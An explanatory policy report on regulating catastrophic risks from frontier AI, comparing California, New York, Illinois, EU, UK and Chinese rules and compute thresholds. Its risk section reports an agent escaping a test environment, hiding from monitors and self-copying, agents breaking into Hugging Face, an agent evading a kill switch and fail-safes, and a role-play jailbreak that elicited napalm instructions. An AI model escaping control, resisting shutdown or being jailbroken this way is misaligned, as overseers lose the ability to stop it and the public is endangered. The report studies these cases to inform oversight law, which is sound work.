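# Preparing regulation for catastrophic AI risks: what a "safety shield" regime would require

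## What is a safety shield regime, and what is it meant to prevent?

A safety shield regime is a body of law that requires developers of the most capable AI models to show, before anyone uses a model, that they have its catastrophic risks under control. It also lets a public authority intervene when they do not. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass casualties or very large-scale damage, and each statute sets its own threshold. The developer is the company that trains the model, not the firms that build products on it or the people who use those products. "Safety shield" is shorthand, not an established legal term. Lawmakers and researchers more often use "frontier AI regulation", which also covers much weaker proposals.

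A regime of this kind has four parts:

1. Duties before use. The developer must complete certain steps before the model goes to work, whether for the public or for the developer's own staff.
2. Risk assessment. The developer must find out what dangerous things the model can do, and estimate the risk that remains once protective measures are in place.
3. Outside checking. Someone whom the developer does not control examines the model, the assessment or both.
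4. A power to intervene. A public authority can delay, restrict or halt a model when the evidence is bad enough.

The requirements of a safety shield regime must be legally binding. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. A safety shield law would impose much the same rule, with a penalty for breaking it. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the government's announcement created no new regulatory powers and placed no obligations on developers.

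Publishing a safety policy is not enough either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American state bills and foreign rules, found four recurring measures, all carried out by the developer: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing dangerous capabilities, and taking steps to reduce the risk. SB 53, a 2025 Californian law that relies mainly on disclosure, goes little further. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the law provides no mechanism to verify that a company keeps its commitments, and does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use. The third and fourth parts of the definition are meant to close those two gaps.

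### How a frontier model comes into use

The models in question are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more narrowly, for highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data, which people can adapt to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The definition says "could" because many of the precautions the paper recommends have to start before anyone knows whether a particular model is dangerous. It excludes narrow systems, even harmful ones such as software built to search for toxic molecules, because their developers can foresee the harm and more targeted rules can cover them.

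Developers first train a frontier language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. This takes a great deal of computation, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Further training then shapes how the model answers and what it can do. The developer's own staff usually start using the model before its release, a stage called internal deployment. The developer then releases the model through a chatbot, through an interface on which other companies build products, or by publishing its weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Once the weights are published, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model.

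The stages overlap more than this order suggests. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that well before a wide release, developers often try models out on a small scale with paid testers and their own employees, and that thieves can also steal a model before release. After release, people can still discover ways to get more out of a model that has not itself changed. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) recall in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a shorter restatement of the 2023 argument, that researchers had wide access to OpenAI's GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered how much it helped to ask the model to think step by step.

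Preventing harm from a capable model involves both evaluating its capabilities and applying safeguards. A capability evaluation tests what the model can do, including when it has tools and an expert writes the prompts. An evaluator might test whether a beginner gets further with a laboratory protocol when the model helps, or whether the model can break into a test network unaided. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, limiting access, or protecting its weights from theft. The risk that remains after safeguards are applied is called residual risk, and a regulator has to judge whether it is acceptable.

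AI safeguards can be easy to bypass or remove. In April 2023, Anderljung and Korinek report, a user got ChatGPT to give instructions for making napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story. Researchers also found that they could remove the safety filters from one of Meta's openly released models with less than $200 worth of technical resources. Developers have improved their defences since then, but once a model's weights are public, its developer still can't control which safeguards stay on.

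### The four risks

Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, named four categories in a proposal to American lawmakers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that slip out of human control, and automated research, in which AI does the work of scientists and engineers. The 2023 list from Anderljung and colleagues also included chemical weapons, and it had mass-produced personalised disinformation instead of automated research. Disinformation can do great damage, but it is hard to fit into a regime built around identifiable catastrophes, which may be one reason it is missing from the later list.

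For biological and chemical weapons, the worry is that a model could help people who have the intent but lack the skill. It could help someone with little training plan the work and diagnose each failed step, as an experienced colleague would. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery program to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. But making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules, and the program was a narrow system of the kind their definition excludes. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, provides stronger evidence. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help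 novices develop such weapons, which is a weaker finding than showing that they would.

A catastrophic cyberattack might begin with a model that finds an unknown flaw in widely used software and writes working attack code. The attacker then runs many copies at once against hospitals, banks and power companies, before the software's maker can release a fix. Milder versions are already happening. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, the British prime minister told members of parliament in November 2026 that the government was treating an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions as AI-enabled, although investigators had not established who was responsible. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

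Loss of control concerns AI agents, which are models that use tools to pursue a task over many steps. Suppose a developer gives an agent a goal and access to computers, and the agent can reach the goal by leaving its test environment. It escapes, hides this from its monitors and copies itself to outside machines. Staff can no longer switch it off because they do not know where it is running. Parts of this scenario have occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions another OpenAI agent that did not respond to a "kill switch" and bypassed several fail-safes until someone stopped it by hand.

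Automated AI research causes harm through the other three risks, and Anthropic's proposal treats it as something that accelerates or amplifies them. For example, a company could use its best model to design and train a successor, which would then do the same work faster. After a few rounds, the company could have a system that can design pathogens or break into networks before its evaluators have written a test for either. Nobody can say with confidence how near this is. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, called itself "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, IBTimes UK reports, but warned that on the current trajectory capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them.

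### Why the rules would come first

Most law deals with harm after it has happened, through prosecutions and lawsuits. Anderljung and Korinek accept that many harmful uses of AI are already crimes, and they want rules on use to continue alongside rules on development. Regulators who act in advance tend to focus on particular settings, such as police work or critical infrastructure. That approach misses someone who builds a weapon at home with a general-purpose chatbot, because they do not work in a regulated sector and will not apply for a permit.

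Some of the harm would also be permanent. Nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread or a model whose weights have leaked. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues note that users had posted the weights on several websites within a week. Fining Meta afterwards would not have undone the leak.

Another difficulty is that a company cannot lose more than it is worth, which weakens its financial incentive to take care. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, starts from the claim that a single failure could do more harm than any victim, deployer or insurer can absorb. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's own expected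 loss is only 1% of its $100 billion value, or $1 billion. If it considers only its own money, it will reject any precaution that costs more than $1 billion, even one that would save everyone else $9 billion. The bill proposes a different remedy, strict liability, under which a developer pays whether or not it was careless. The example suggests that, however strict the rule, damages alone would leave the company's expected loss far below the expected harm.

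Competition can also discourage safety work. Anderljung and Korinek argue that training a frontier model costs so much that companies will face strong incentives to deploy widely, even without adequate safeguards, to earn the money back. A developer that spends three extra months on testing gives its rivals three months of sales. A common rule removes that disadvantage, at least among companies under the same law.

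Companies sometimes hold back without being required to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). That is a significant delay in this industry, but the company could have chosen not to make it. Amodei seems to recognize this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

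### The 2023 proposal

The paper by Anderljung and colleagues is an early, full statement of the idea. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though a listed author need not endorse every claim. They based their argument on three problems: dangerous capabilities can arise without anyone predicting or detecting them, developers cannot reliably keep a deployed model from causing harm, and models spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. They concluded that regulation has to cover a model's whole life, from development to the changes people make after release.

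*Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* proposes three building blocks. The first is a process for setting safety standards and revising them often. The second is visibility for regulators, through registration, reporting duties and whistleblower protection. The third is a way to ensure compliance. This could be voluntary certification, an authority that can impose fines, or a licence that companies need to deploy a model, or perhaps even to develop one. The paper describes self-regulation as a useful start but unlikely to be enough.

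The first building block of this scheme contains two of the four parts of a safety shield regime, risk assessment and outside checking. Its initial standards would have developers assess a model's dangerous capabilities before release, let external experts scrutinise the model, use the results to decide whether and how to deploy it, and repeat the process when new information comes in. The last block contains the power to intervene. It depends on the first because an authority needs a standard for deciding whether to grant a licence. The 2023 paper proposing the scheme found that a robust set of evaluation methods did not yet exist.

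They were cautious about licensing, which they reserved for the highest-risk activities and feared would be too burdensome for the models of the day. They found two American precedents for controlling development itself, in which the law treats research as a hazard in its own right. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government and submit to inspections.

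For the riskiest systems, Anderljung and Korinek suggested a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The company would make the case and the regulator would probe it. In their view, the burden of proof should fall on the company because it knows much more than the regulator. They also noted that information may not be enough without the power to act on it. If the Department of Commerce had learned at the start of 2024 that a company was about to deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, it was unclear what the government could have done.

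### Harm that nobody has yet seen

One objection is that the catastrophes have not happened. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a November note from the law firm Baker Botts, observes that the incidents disclosed by leading laboratories have so far involved no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. A committee analysis for the California Assembly called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" for now, though possibly catastrophic. *United States*, the lawyer Jonathan Tam's survey of the emerging American rules, also treats the likelihood and timing of the worst outcomes as uncertain.

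Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology and burden research that makes models safer.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 he saw a high risk that legislation would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers, so Anthropic backed disclosure laws instead. He now says the risks are "clearly here" and wants binding rules, with testing and blocking powers modelled on aircraft regulation. Such a law would cover his own company, which could bear the cost more easily than a smaller rival. His evidence is also narrower than his conclusion. It comes chiefly from cybersecurity,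 where he points to what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can do, and this is the only one of four risk categories in which he claims to have seen the danger plainly. He believes biological risks "may soon follow", with serious risks from autonomous AI perhaps not far behind.

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak reassurance, because the record mostly covers older, less capable models. It also makes rules harder to write, because an AI regulator would have to set its first thresholds from test results, near misses and argument, whereas aviation authorities wrote many of their rules in response to crashes.

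## What do existing laws require before a model is released?

As of December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a developer to get official permission before releasing a frontier model. The laws in force mostly require developers to document how they handle severe risks, publish part of that document, follow it, and report certain accidents. The European Union goes further by letting officials act against a dangerous model once it is on the market. China comes closest to a permit system, although its officials designed that system mainly to control what chatbots tell the public.

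Three American states have enacted frontier AI safety laws. This section starts with California's because New York and Illinois borrowed much of its wording.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's note *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

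The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

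1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The Act does not define "foreseeable". In ordinary legal use, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could have anticipated it, even if it was unlikely. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a think-tank explainer, contrasts this standard with an earlier version of New York's bill, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. If a company estimates a 2% chance that its model will help someone release a pathogen, that harm is foreseeable but not probable. Courts would have to decide whether a 2% risk is also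 "material".

The word "foreseeable" also has a drawback, because it excludes dangers from capabilities that no reasonable developer could have anticipated. These dangers are not catastrophic risks in law, and the duties that depend on the definition do not apply to them until someone notices them.

The second item on the list is narrower than it looks, because a criminal who directs a model in an attack on a hospital network is providing human oversight. Even if the attack cost $5 billion, it would probably fall outside the definition unless the model had also evaded its user's or developer's control. Yet criminals using AI as a tool are a large part of the cyber risk that people worry about. The Act also excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and drops in a company's share price.

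### What the state laws make developers do

All three states' laws cover "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. California's Act lists ten topics for the framework, including how the company sets its capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risk from internal use of a model, but the company decides what to write on each. The Act sets no test that a model must pass and no level of risk that rules out a release.

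The duty tied to release is to publish a transparency report, which every frontier developer must do "before, or concurrently with" making a new model available to others. The basic report includes details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. But a developer can publish the report and release the model at the same time, which leaves outsiders no time to read the report and object before release. It can also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes and justifies the redactions.

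The most demanding duty in SB 53 is probably the requirement that a large developer comply with its own framework, which goes beyond disclosure. If a company has promised not to release a model above some threshold without particular safeguards, breaking that promise is illegal. However, the company can change its framework without anyone's agreement, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. On a plain reading, a developer whose model crossed the threshold in its framework could raise the threshold, release the model and explain the change a month later. The explanation would have to be honest, because the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

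After release, developers must report "critical safety incidents". California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer whose weights were stolen by a foreign intelligence service would not have to report the theft to California until someone was hurt.

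Lawyers could argue either way about whether the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would count. Without an injury or a billion dollars of damage, it would count only under the remaining heading, which covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

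California caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, as do the corresponding clauses in New York and Illinois. For a developer that large, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model above the compute threshold, have to publish a transparency report, and face no fine under those clauses for failing to publish it.

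### New York and Illinois add registration and audits

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment that finalized it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, cuts the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to run the law. The office can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements.

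In New York, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but the Act gives the office no stated power to reject a filing because a model is unsafe. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs.

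The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, has a similar registration rule and the same 72-hour deadline and penalties. It adds a yearly independent audit. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a note from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) single out the audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later.

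The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor does not certify that a model is safe, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework should pass.

Legislators in California and New York considered mandatory outside evaluation and dropped it. According to CSIS, the requirement was added to California's SB 53 in July 2025 but left out of the final text, and New York legislators removed it from the original RAISE bill because of fierce opposition. California returned to the subject in September 2026 with SB 813 (text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which would assess AI risks, but developers do not have to hire one.

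*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the SB 813 scheme voluntary. The law offers companies a modest incentive, because an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from a model, though it does not decide the case.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk" once a developer places them on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A systemic risk is one that comes from the most capable models and has a significant impact on the Union, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition also uses the word "foreseeable", but it sets no minimum number of deaths. According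 to CSIS, it covers large-scale manipulation, disruption of infrastructure and environmental damage, which the American states leave out. The EU's compute threshold is also lower, and the European Commission can designate models that fall below it.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act defines which models count as posing systemic risk. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Article 53 covers technical documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training data, and Article 54 requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 sets the main safety duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

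Article 55 requires a company to reduce the risk whatever its framework contains, although the article does not specify how much reduction is enough. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a company must describe its approach to mitigation and then follow it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined that month. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this some other way. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory writes a framework, assesses each model and sends a report to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. It also commits not to proceed with a model if it finds the systemic risk unacceptable. Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so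 the strictness of this commitment depends largely on whether the AI Office is willing to challenge those criteria.

Companies that have signed the Code must report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They have five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, even if no one is hurt. This closes the gap in the American definition for those companies.

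The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, or 500 times the highest penalty for a single repeat violation in New York. Even so, a developer can release a model before the Commission has examined it.

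| Law | Who is covered | Due before or at release | What the developer reports | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51–55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk on the EU market | Notification, documentation, evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation | Serious incidents, without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
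| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published framework and transparency report | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; internal-use risk summaries, normally every three months | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours; internal-use summaries as in California | Attorney General; office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for not filing |
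| Illinois SB 315 (in stages from January 2027) | As in California | As in New York, with the framework from 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly audit report from 2028 | Attorney General; state emergency management agency | As in New York |
| California SB 813 (from January 2027) | Auditors that seek state approval | Nothing | Approved auditors report yearly on their methods and independence | Government Operations Agency | No fine; the agency will set rules for ending an approval |

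### No federal statute, and a fight over state law

Congress has passed no comparable law. In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary arrangement under which companies can give the government access to models before release. According to CSIS, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. CSIS also reports that on 12 June the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The government can therefore restrict a model, but export controls concern foreign access and impose no general safety duty on developers.

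The federal debate is mostly about whether states should be allowed to regulate AI. Under the American constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, which is called pre-emption. Congress can also bar states from legislating on a whole subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried other ways to limit them. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband grants from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". A White House framework followed in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that some state AI laws are already pre-empted.

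None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue, but they still have to win in court. The administration can also apply pressure in other ways. In February it wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a state bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports much like California's. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

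Industry's case for pre-emption is mainly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cautions that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

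The cost argument is weaker for catastrophic risk than for AI law in general. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate in December 2026, the group's president, Matt Schruers, used online age verification as his example of conflicting state rules. The three frontier laws share their definitions and most of their duties. A law firm's note, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), even calls them a de facto national standard. The laws could still diverge, especially if New York's new office uses its power to write rules.

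Supporters of state action reply that AI moves faster than Congress. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, accepts that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objects to freezing state law in the meantime. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said in the same debate. In June 2026 he and 202 other state lawmakers had signed a letter against a three-year freeze in a House draft.

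California and Illinois have both allowed for a federal law. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the state may let a company follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state rule. Illinois may do the same for all the requirements in its Act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. As introduced, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what the three state laws do. In November Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a minimum, so states could keep more protective ones.

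Somebody would then have to decide what "more protective" means. A state law with a 72-hour reporting deadline and no audits is stricter on reporting but laxer on audits than a federal law with a 15-day deadline and audits. Trahan has not released the full text. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judge in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what form any federal AI effort will take and that states may move faster.

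### The United Kingdom and China

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative plans, the British government promised to seek binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation, and no British statute gives the Institute or a minister a specific power to stop a model's release.

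On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". He asked the Institute to publish the letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks. His office's press release, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, calls for international agreement on four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
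2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first three resemble parts of a safety shield regime, but they are principles for negotiation and do not settle who would step in or on what evidence. Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to sign them as a "Manchester Compact" at a summit in November 2027, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. The United States is a member, but Trump has dismissed the need for guardrails. A compact without American support would not cover most of the leading developers, because they are based in the United States.

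In the UK, the government is relying on its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten security rules for data centres and for services such as health, energy and water. The bill should help potential victims withstand an attack, but it would not require a developer to show that a model is safe.

China regulates generative AI services through its Interim Measures of 2023. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the authorities review such services before launch. They can also order a company to suspend a service. The assessment mostly covers prohibited content, such as material that threatens state power, as well as discrimination and privacy. The Measures set no threshold for mass-casualty harm and do not cover a model that a company keeps for its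 own use.

### Which parts of a shield exist

Risk assessment is the most common of the four parts, though American developers largely decide for themselves how to do it. The power to intervene is the rarest. None of the three state laws authorises an official to delay or withdraw a model on safety grounds, and CSIS found that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York do not include the shutdown requirement from the vetoed SB 1047.

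| Jurisdiction | Duties before use | Risk assessment | Outside checking | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, before a model goes on the market | Yes | Partly: the Commission can evaluate models, but the Act requires no outside evaluation before release | Yes, since August 2026 |
| California | Partly: disclosure at the moment of release | Yes, under the developer's own framework | Voluntary | No, only fines |
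| New York | Partly, from 2027: disclosure and registration | As in California, from 2027 | No, although developers must disclose any they use | No, only fines |
| Illinois | Partly, from 2027: as in New York | As in California, from 2028 | Yes, from 2028, but only of compliance | No, only fines |
| US federal government | No | Voluntary testing | Voluntary testing | No general safety power; export controls in some cases |
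| United Kingdom | No | Voluntary testing | Voluntary, through the AI Security Institute | No |
| China | Yes, for services open to the public | Yes, mainly of content | Yes, by the state | Yes, over public services |

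## Which developers and models should the law cover?

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations of training compute, a tenth of the 10^26 that the three American states use. Neither figure marks a known point of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that no research finding ties 10^26 to catastrophic risk. California's vetoed SB 1047 also used 10^26, and the bill's supporters mostly defended that threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

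A legislature can decide which developers and models to cover by training compute, company size, or what the model can do. Compute is the easiest to know early, capability is the most directly related to the danger, and company size changes most slowly. Each criterion misses some dangerous models. A good law would probably use compute and size to decide who must test, and include a separate power to cover dangerous models that both criteria miss.

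### Counting the computation

A frontier training run takes so much hardware that developers have to plan it, so they know roughly how much computation the run will use before it starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore expect developers to estimate this amount before the main run and to notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold. This affects few companies, since only a handful can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

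For a standard language model, the usual estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights), and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of 6 is used because each parameter takes about two operations per token to make a prediction and about four more to calculate the correction. For models that use only part of their network for each token, P is the number of active parameters.

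Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (200 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the EU's line and less than a fifth of California's.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. One of the Commission's examples assumes Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 10,000 chips would finish the example run in about six weeks.

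The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may really have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

Deciding which computation to count is harder. The Commission includes the computation a developer uses to generate private synthetic data, even for samples it discards. It excludes safety testing and failed experiments that contributed only to the staff's knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise further questions, such as whether repeated work counts twice when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. They also note that a model may keep learning after release, and that a covered model may design the architecture of a successor that needs far less compute than the threshold. If American states answer these questions differently, the same model could count as a frontier model in one state but not in another.

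### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A year from now, a developer could match the example model with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. A year after that, it would need 2 × 10^24. These later models would be as capable and as dangerous as the one the EU covers today.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, collects estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the highest rate, the example model would need only 3 × 10^23 FLOP after one year. The compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall below the EU's threshold in about 25 months at the lowest rate and in less than seven months at the highest.

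Legislators can't use a range this wide to decide when to lower the threshold, but even at the lowest estimate, the example model would fall below the EU's threshold in just over six months. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament, but there is a limit to how low it can go. *The Closing Window* argues that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

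Meanwhile, developers keep using more computation to train models, so a fixed threshold also covers more and more of them. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These counts are probably too low, since companies do not always disclose their training compute. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado cites Epoch's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold of 10^26 could therefore cover a couple of hundred models by 2030, many of them unremarkable by then, and still miss a dangerous model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

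### What training compute leaves out

Even an up-to-date threshold would measure only training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. It tends to do better the longer it runs on a question. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although SB 1047's threshold would almost certainly have missed it.

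In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests, as a hypothetical illustration, that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or tries many answers. He finds that the EU Act's threshold does not count the computation a model uses to answer, and neither did the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked.

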